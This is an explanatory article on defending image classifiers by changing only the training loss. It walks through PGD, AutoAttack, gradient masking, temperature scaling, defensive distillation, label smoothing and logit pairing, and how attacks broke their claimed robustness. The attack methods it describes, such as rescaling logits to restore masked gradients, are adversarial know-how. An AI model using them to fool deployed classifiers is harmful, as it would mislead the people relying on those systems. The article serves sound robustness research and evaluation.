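# Defending neural networks by changing only the training loss

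## Cross-entropy, adversarial examples and what a change of loss can alter

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "frog". Its behaviour depends on its architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers, and on its weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside those layers. To set the weights, a training program runs batches of labelled pictures through the network, uses a formula called the loss to score how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

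Networks trained in this way do very well on ordinary pictures but very badly on pictures that somebody has deliberately altered, even when the alteration is too small for a person to see. Some defences filter the input first or add random layers to the network. A loss-only defence changes the quantity minimised in training and leaves the deployed network's architecture unchanged. Much of its appeal is that the finished network runs as fast as an undefended one and needs no new software. Whether the network is also harder to fool has to be measured, and researchers have made so many mistakes in measuring this that the methods need as much explanation as the losses.

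### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The network gives each class a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

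CE = −log p_y

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the network has three classes, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of cat is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. The loss is −log 0.665 = 0.408. The table compares this with two other sets of logits for the same picture.

| Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy |
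|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 |
| 2, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.665, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.408 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.143 |

The first two rows have the same loss because the cat's probability is the only number that enters it. How the other 0.335 divides between dog and frog makes no difference. To an attacker it might make a good deal of difference, since in the first row the dog is only one logit behind the cat and in the second the nearest rival is 1.38 behind. (The gradient of the loss is less blind than its value: it pushes each wrong logit down in proportion to that class's probability, so the dog gets the harder push.)

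In the third row, every logit is doubled. The ranking of the classes is unchanged, but the loss is almost two thirds lower. Training can therefore lower cross-entropy by scaling up the logits, without changing any decisions. Much of the work on replacement losses starts from one of these two properties.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by no more than a stated limit called epsilon (ε), so that the model gets it wrong. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may move each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that such limits match real-world threats poorly, but defended them, arguing that a model which fails against such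 small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. Move every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The change to each input stays tiny, but n is large (a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values), and the tiny changes add up. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and built a one-step attack on it, the fast gradient sign method:

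x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with ε = 0.25.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a defended model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack, and the figure is incomplete without the attack's name.

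### Projected gradient descent, step by step

One large step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many small ones instead, with an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The attack begins at a random point within the limit around the original picture. It computes the gradient of the loss there, moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value that has strayed outside the limit back to the edge. Then it repeats. Take one pixel value of 100 with a limit of 8, so that anything from 92 to 108 is permitted, and a step of 2. If the random start is 105 and the gradient is positive, the value goes to 107. Another positive gradient would take it to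 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, because the other 3,071 values have moved too, the value comes back down to 106. (The name speaks of descent although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues tested one of their own defended CIFAR-10 networks in this way. It classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, to 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

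### AutoAttack

A PGD attack with badly chosen settings makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed in particular the fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy as the loss to maximize. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

The first is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss found has stopped rising.

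A second attack uses the same step rule but climbs a different quantity, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the first row of the table, this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. The third row, with doubled logits, gives −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5 as well, so a defence cannot disrupt this attack just by rescaling its logits. The second row, which has the same cross-entropy as the first, gives −1. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

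The third part, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that alters the decision, rather than maximizing the loss within the limit. Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

AutoAttack counts a network as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. A network by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, shows why combining different attacks matters. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.28%. The two PGD variants cut that to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack cut it to 20.44%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Together, the four attacks cut it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. Across 49 models without random components, accuracy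 under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for thirteen.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some papers use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB on the grounds that it did not threaten the models under test, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The difference is small, but some of the improvements reported in defence papers are not much larger.

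### Why a robust accuracy is only an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the attack was too weak to find one. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defence, so the true figure can be lower than the measured one but never higher. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack while a defender has to show that none is possible. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it covers only the test images it has been run on.

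Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if a picture counts as robust only when no attack fools it. Suppose that, out of ten pictures, one attack fools pictures 1 to 3 and another fools pictures 4 to 6. Each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, so reporting the worse of the two results would give 70%. But together the attacks fool six pictures, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for taking the worst case for each picture, as AutoAttack does.

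A common reason for a weak attack is gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are little help in finding them. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it can miss a misclassified point close to the image if the loss surface there is flat, or so jagged that the local slope is uninformative. Xiao's network is an example, since its layers switch signals on and off abruptly, and a random search beat both PGD variants. Athalye and colleagues listed random search beating gradient-based attacks as a warning sign of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that outperform iterative ones and attacks that still fail when the perturbation limit is so large that any classifier should be fooled. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and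 one partially.

Those seven defences mostly altered the network or its input, but a changed loss can also mask gradients, for instance by making the logits so large that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the testing literature, cites evidence that even one well-established version of adversarial training masks gradients under certain batch sizes and learning rates.

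Evaluators can counter masking with an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. If the defence flattens cross-entropy, for example, the attacker maximises a different quantity. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they tested, although nearly all had already faced what their designers considered adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. AutoAttack is not tailored to each defence in this way, and Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test. A poor score under AutoAttack is therefore enough to show that a defence fails, but a defence that scores well may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack, especially if it uses a loss that no attacker has yet studied.

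*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack used to evaluate a defence by altering the defence so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure against the original defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

### Where a defence can change the loss

The simplest change is to keep training on clean images but replace cross-entropy with another loss or add a term to it. Examples include label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The hope is that changing the scores a network gives to clean images will also make its predictions harder to change by perturbing the input. Because the loss is computed only on clean images, training doesn't show whether this works, and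 robustness has to be tested separately.

A sensitivity penalty comes closer to the problem. It keeps cross-entropy and adds a term for how steeply the loss changes with the input, for example

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the loss barely changes when the pixels do, small alterations should do little harm. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, however, and a surface that is level at one point may drop away well within the limit.

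The remaining option is a loss on adversarial inputs, which is to say adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted change δ to each picture that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the program then updates the weights as if the perturbed picture were the training picture. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry's experiments.

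Not everyone would call adversarial training a change of loss. It leaves the network unchanged, but it generates new training inputs at every step, which resembles data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with cropped or flipped copies. The ambiguity goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who within a few lines described the method as a form of data augmentation and as training with "an adversarial objective function". Later papers classify it differently. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, puts adversarial training under the heading "Data Augment". *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, splits the method between two categories, with the generation of adversarial examples under data and the choice of loss function under training configurations. By contrast, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reserves the term for techniques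 such as cropping, which it studies as an addition to adversarial training.

The better argument seems to lie with those who call it a loss. Cropped copies are the same whatever the network's weights, whereas the worst-case perturbation depends on the weights at that moment, and the program must find it again after they change. The inner maximum is a function of the same weights, picture and label as plain cross-entropy, with no new labelled data. For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, Goodfellow and colleagues could even solve it on paper. With labels y of +1 or −1, ordinary training minimises log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where w are the weights and b a constant, and adversarial training minimises

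log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbed inputs have vanished from the formula and only an altered loss is left. Deep networks allow no such solution, which is why the program has to generate examples.

Whether adversarial training counts as a change to the loss or to the data affects any verdict on loss-only defences, because it has the best record under attack. Of the nine 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, it was one of only two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. If it counts as a change to the data, the remaining loss-only defences are a much weaker group.

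### What the extra passes cost

Training compute is easiest to measure in passes through the network. A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Standard training needs one of each per batch. A new loss on clean inputs usually adds almost no compute, because calculating it from a few logits takes far less arithmetic than running the layers. A sensitivity penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes roughly one more backward pass.

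In adversarial training, each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the weight update requires one more. Training with k steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or roughly eleven times as much for ten steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 391 batches of up to 128, so one run through the data takes 391 forward and backward passes in standard training and 4,301 with ten-step PGD.

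Taking fewer steps reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. A single step requires only twice the computation of standard training, but the defense can fail. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network on one-step examples that started from the unaltered picture, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. A random starting point raised that to 44.01%. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead used each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. For comparison, they cited a conventional seven-step run that took about seven times as long as standard training, slightly less than the factor of eight expected from counting passes.

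## Raising the softmax temperature during training

The smallest possible change to cross-entropy is to divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The training loss becomes

CE_T = −log { exp(z_y/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)] }

With T = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A higher temperature draws the probabilities closer together, so the network has to produce larger logits to reach the same loss. After training, the developer runs the network at T = 1. The method adds one division per logit during training.

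Networks trained at high temperatures look almost invulnerable to a standard PGD attack. The explanation lies in the loss gradient that PGD follows.

### How large logits stop the attack

Taking the logarithm of the softmax splits cross-entropy into two parts:

CE = −z_y + log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Now differentiate with respect to the input x. The first part gives −∇ₓz_y. The second gives the gradient of every logit, weighted by exp(z_i) over the sum of the exponentials, and that weight is just the probability p_i. Collecting the terms for the correct class y gives

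∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i  (sum over the wrong classes)

The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the formula simplifies to

∇ₓCE = Σ p_i ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)  (sum over the wrong classes)

The gradient with respect to the image contains a term for each wrong class, which points towards that class and is weighted by its probability. When p_y is close to one, all those probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

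PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient should work as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel then doesn't move. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, or roughly exp(−103). Any class whose logit is more than about 103 below the highest logit therefore gets a probability of exactly zero.

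Suppose a ten-class network trained at T = 100 puts the correct class 5 ahead of all the others after the division. In training, that gives the correct class a probability of about 0.94, which is confident but not extreme. Without the division the gap is 500. Each wrong class now has a probability of exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero. Every term in the gradient disappears, and PGD leaves the picture at its random starting point. (In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about exp(−744), so the same network would still have a gradient. A defence that depends on the number format of the attacker's computer should raise suspicion.)

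Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. The network makes the same decision on every image with or without the division, so its adversarial examples are the same too. Any real protection has to come from how training at a high temperature changes the weights.

### Near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100. Clean accuracy was 94.26% at T = 1 and 95.05% at T = 100. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, was 0% at T = 1 and 94.29% at T = 100.

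That would mean the attack lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. For comparison, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists fifteen published CIFAR-10 defences tested at about the same limit, and the best of them kept 65.87% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Xuan and colleagues also ran the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one. This objective has no exponentials, so large logits can't make its gradient round to zero in the same way. The network trained at T = 100 kept 37.32% accuracy under this attack, far below 94.29%. Even 37.32% overstates the network's robustness, because the C&W attack missed adversarial examples that existed: it left the ordinary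 network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced that network to 0%.

Bokai Yang, one of the three, had already reported a better test in a master's thesis on the same work, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data* (Yang, 2024), whose appendix covers further attacks. The thesis's PGD figures match the later paper's to two decimal places, so the networks are evidently the same. The table shows the paper's results beside the thesis's results for Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free random search.

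| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 0.54% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 0.83% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 2.95% |

Random search reduced the network's accuracy from 95% to 2.95%. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so raising the temperature to 100 can have added at most about three percentage points of real robustness. AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy only reduced accuracy to 84.63%, because its automatic step size doesn't help when the gradient is zero.

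The PGD results also change abruptly between T = 10 and T = 30. Rounding would produce such a change, but it is hard to see why real robustness would appear so suddenly. If the logit gap after division by T stays near 5, the gap at test time grows from 50 to 150 between those two temperatures, passing 103, the point at which 32-bit probabilities round to zero.

Yang also tried a second form of C&W, which looks for a small change without imposing a fixed limit, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Accuracy under this attack fell from 19.09% at T = 1 to 0.53% at T = 100. The attack weighs the size of the change against the gap in the logits at a fixed ratio, so larger logits, which can hinder other attacks, probably help this one by giving misclassification more weight.

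The gain in clean accuracy is more believable, though it is modest and does not appear in every experiment. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 74.58% at T = 1 to 77.14% at T = 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, it peaked at T = 10 and fell below its T = 1 value by T = 100. Xuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, but its clean accuracy did not improve.

### The authors' explanation

Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the effect of temperature on training, not to rounding. At a low temperature, the wrong class with the highest score dominates each update, so training mainly corrects the network's most likely mistake. At a high temperature, the wrong classes get nearly equal weight. The researchers measured the distance from each image's internal representation to the final-layer weights of each wrong class, and found that these distances became more alike as the temperature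 rose, up to a point.

On this view, no wrong class is an obvious target for an untargeted attack, because the gradient combines weak pulls towards all of them at once.

But both halves of the explanation concern how hard adversarial examples are to find, and neither gives a reason to think there are fewer of them, so confusing an attack this way does not make the network robust. They also argue that the correct class almost drops out of the gradient once its probability is near one. This conflicts with the formula above, where the correct class's weight, 1 − p_y, always equals the combined weight of all the wrong classes. Only rounding can make the two differ.

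They ran their attacks at T = 1 because they thought this would avoid weakening the attack's gradients. For a network trained at T = 100, however, attacking at T = 1 does weaken the gradients, and dividing the logits by 100 would restore them.

They acknowledge that the defence fails against targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, but they give no figures. They also do not count the DLR loss and FAB as untargeted, because both end up targeting a particular wrong class. Even if that description is fair, the network is still vulnerable, because an attacker can try every wrong class in turn and needs only one success to produce an adversarial example.

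In a last experiment they added the temperature to adversarial training, using the sum of two losses:

L = CE(z(x)/T, y) + CE(z(x′), y)

Here x′ is the adversarial version of the image x, and only the clean term has the division. Raising T from 1 to 70 increased PGD accuracy from 42.63% to 49.16% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.67% to 84.28%. The gain might be real, but these networks were tested only against PGD, the attack that high temperatures are known to disable.

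### Defensive distillation, the same idea in 2016

Defensive distillation, an earlier method proposed by Papernot and colleagues, also raised the temperature during training but used an extra network. The developer first trains a teacher network at a high temperature and has it label the training pictures with probabilities, so a handwritten 7 might be labeled 80% seven and 20% one. A second network of the same size then trains on those soft labels at the same temperature. For deployment, the developer resets the temperature to 1, which Papernot and McDaniel (2016) described in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* as a way to make the predictions more confident.

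In the first results on handwritten digits, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Within months, Carlini and Wagner modified that attack and reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner traced the cause to the size of the logits. The absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at T = 100, where the gradients mostly rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker could repair the older gradient attack by dividing the logits by T again. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which work on the logits directly, succeeded on every image. With distillation, the average distance needed to reach a randomly chosen target class rose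 from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Because the attacks never failed, Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation had added almost no value. They then trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack found.

They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, then gave them to the distilled network. With a wide enough margin, all of them fooled it, though the margin had to be about twice as large as for an undefended network.

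Dividing the logits by T did not make the one-step fast gradient sign attack succeed, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. According to Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distillation can even leave a network more vulnerable than one with no defence.

Training at a high temperature is defensive distillation without the teacher network. Xuan and colleagues took their C&W attack from the paper that broke defensive distillation, but they do not discuss that defence.

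### Undoing the scaling

An attacker can correct for a network's large logits without knowing what caused them. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD on cross-entropy. Without rescaling, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Rescaling alone gave a far lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

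Yu and colleagues turned the division into a general method. At each step of the attack they divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest, then multiply by a factor t that they choose to keep rounding errors small:

L = CE(t · z / (z_largest − z_second), y)

With t = 1, a gap of 500 becomes a gap of 1, which restores the gradient. They also tested Atzmon's network, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. PGD on plain cross-entropy only reduced this to 79.12%, but the same attack with the rescaled loss reduced it to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% reached by AutoAttack's full set of attacks. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent retest of the temperature-trained networks, but this loss would be the obvious one to use.

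Researchers still propose protecting networks by rescaling their logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying them by a random positive number at test time to mislead attackers who see only the network's scores. The predicted class stays the same, but the gap between the top two classes fluctuates, and many such attacks use that gap to judge their progress. An attacker could cancel the random factor by tracking a ratio of two gaps instead, as the DLR loss does.

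### False and possibly real gains on text

Large logits are one form of miscalibration, meaning that a network's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that miscalibration alone can make text classifiers appear robust. Their main example classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is right on 88.96% of unaltered reviews. The attacks swap words for similar ones or introduce misspellings.

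The experiment scaled up the trained network's logits at test time, without retraining, which cannot change any of its decisions. The attacker was then allowed to undo the scaling. To do this, the attacker picks the temperature at which the network's probabilities best fit a set of labelled reviews, searches for adversarial examples on a copy rescaled to that temperature, and tries them on the original. The table gives accuracy under four attacks.

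| Attack | Ordinary network | Logits scaled up | Scaled up, attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words) | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS (words) | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Some of these attacks don't use gradients. They change the input and check whether the network's confidence drops, which provides very little information when the confidence is 99.98% on every input.

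This false robustness can also arise by accident. One published adversarial training method raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.54%, but accuracy fell back to 18.36% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues traced the false gain to a step that normalises gradients during training, which had made the network extremely overconfident. When they added that step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.22%, then fell to 18.79% after recalibration.

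They nevertheless believe that training at a high temperature has a smaller but real benefit. Networks trained at T = 200 did better than those trained at T = 1 even after the attacker had recalibrated. Accuracy rose from 32.40% to 35.83% under BAE, from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on clean text fell by one point. A high temperature also helped when they combined it with several kinds of adversarial training, except that a network already trained on DeepWordBug's examples did about a point worse against that attack.

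These figures deserve more weight than the PGD results on images because they were measured after the correction that revealed the false gains. The simple recalibration had also worked well on overconfident networks, which high-temperature training tends to produce. It worked badly on underconfident networks, for which the attacker had to search for the most damaging temperature. Apart from the rescaling, though, the attacks used their software library's default settings, and an attack designed for these networks might find more adversarial examples.

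It is also unclear why training at a high temperature would help. Raina and colleagues suggest that it pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker must shift them more to change the prediction. But multiplying the logits by a constant also pushes them apart, and their experiment shows that this gives no protection. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

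## Logit squeezing, label smoothing and logit pairing

Training at a high temperature makes a network's logits very large. Several defences from 2018 and 2019 instead added terms to the loss that keep the logits small or make them similar from one picture to another. They too scored well against PGD with standard settings and badly against stronger attacks. Here the gradients pointed the attack in the wrong direction rather than rounding to zero.

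### Four losses and what they cost

In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share α of that target and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

L = −(1 − α + α/K) log p_y − (α/K) Σ log p_i  (sum over the wrong classes)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the loss in terms of the margins M_i = z_y − z_i, the leads that the correct class has over each wrong one:

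L = log[1 + Σ exp(−M_i)] + (α/K) Σ M_i

The first part is plain cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margins grow. The second part rises with the margins, so the total loss is lowest at a finite margin. This best margin is log(0.91/0.01), or 4.5, for α = 0.1 and log(0.19/0.09), or 0.75, for α = 0.9. In Fu's CIFAR-10 networks, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 with α = 0.9.

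Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed the other three losses. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly:

L = CE + β‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, ‖z‖ is 2.24. Doubling the logits lowers cross-entropy from 0.408 to 0.143 but doubles ‖z‖ to 4.47, so with β = 0.5 the total loss rises from 1.53 to 2.38.

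Clean logit pairing picks two unaltered training pictures at random and penalises the distance between their logits:

L = CE + λ‖z(x₁) − z(x₂)‖²

With ten equally common classes, nine out of ten pairs show different classes, so this loss looks counterproductive. The network has to rank the classes differently for the two pictures while keeping the logits close, which it can do only if the logits are small. Kannan and colleagues included the loss as a control, to see what pairing did without adversarial examples. It worked so well that they suspected small logits were the reason, and they tried squeezing to test this.

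The method they had meant to test was adversarial logit pairing, which pairs a picture x with its own adversarial version x′:

L = CE(z(x), y) + CE(z(x′), y) + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Adversarial training teaches a network that an altered cat is still a cat, but nothing in its loss links the altered picture to that particular cat. The pairing term supplies the link. (TRADES, a later method, ties the two outputs together with a KL term on the probabilities instead.)

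Of the four losses, only adversarial logit pairing needs adversarial examples, and the other three add almost no computation. Adversarial logit pairing also trains on the clean pictures, which takes one more pass per batch than ordinary adversarial training, so with ten-step PGD it takes about twelve times as much computation as standard training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues trained for about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

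### Why small logits looked promising

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, made the fullest case that these cheap losses could replace adversarial training. They treated each logit as a straight-line function of the pixels near a given picture. To make a wrong class j overtake the correct class y, an attacker has to close the gap between their logits, and the speed at which the gap closes depends on how much the two gradients differ. The smallest change per pixel that succeeds is then

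ε = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The approximation is crude but did well on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained network it predicted an accuracy of 54.97% at the usual limit, and a one-step attack left 56.22%.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap, although the formula suggests that a robust network should have a wide one. The ratio still rises because the difference between the gradients shrinks by a larger factor. Suppose an ordinary network has a logit gap of 15 and a gradient difference of 1,000, which gives ε = 0.015, or about 4/255. If adversarial training cuts the gap to 3 and the gradient difference to 60, ε rises to 0.05, or about 13/255.

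Small logits and small gradients thus occurred together, and Shafahi and colleagues reasoned that reducing the logits might also reduce the gradients. They also found that adversarial training on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the next-to-last layer inactive. Label smoothing and logit squeezing, each combined with random noise on the training images, left about the same number inactive.

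However, a network can shrink its logits without becoming harder to fool. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 shrinks the fraction's numerator and denominator tenfold, so ε doesn't change. Something like this happened in Shafahi's experiments with label smoothing alone. The gradients shrank, but so did the logit gap, and 40-step PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.00%.

The high accuracy depended on the noise, though noise alone was not enough. Training with Gaussian noise and plain cross-entropy gave about 11% accuracy under the same attack, while noise with label smoothing gave 79.12%. Shafahi and colleagues argued that the noise extends the flattening effect of the loss from the training images to the region around them, where adversarial examples lie. Kannan and colleagues also got their best results with clean logit pairing by adding noise. The low-compute defences that scored well therefore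 changed the training data as well as the loss.

### The claims

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi's best squeezed network correctly classified 92.68% of clean images and 52.55% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. Mądry's adversarially trained network scored 87.25% and 45.84%. The squeezed network needed 160,000 weight updates, while adversarial training used as much computation as 640,000 updates. On MNIST, adversarial training did better, scoring 93.20% against 83.60% for the best low-compute alternative.

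Shafahi and colleagues tried to break their own result with stronger attacks. On a similar squeezed network, running PGD from nine random starting points instead of one lowered accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86%. When they attacked the gap between the logits rather than cross-entropy, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%. They conceded that adversarial training was better against such long attacks, but they saw no sign of masked gradients.

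Kannan and colleagues made a larger claim for adversarial logit pairing. Nobody had successfully defended an ImageNet classifier against an attacker who knew its weights, and the best earlier network was 1.5% accurate under such an attack. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered pictures raised this to 3.9%. Adding the pairing term raised it to 27.9%, with 72% accuracy on clean pictures. A different architecture reached 30.2% under attack with pairing and 1.6% with label smoothing.

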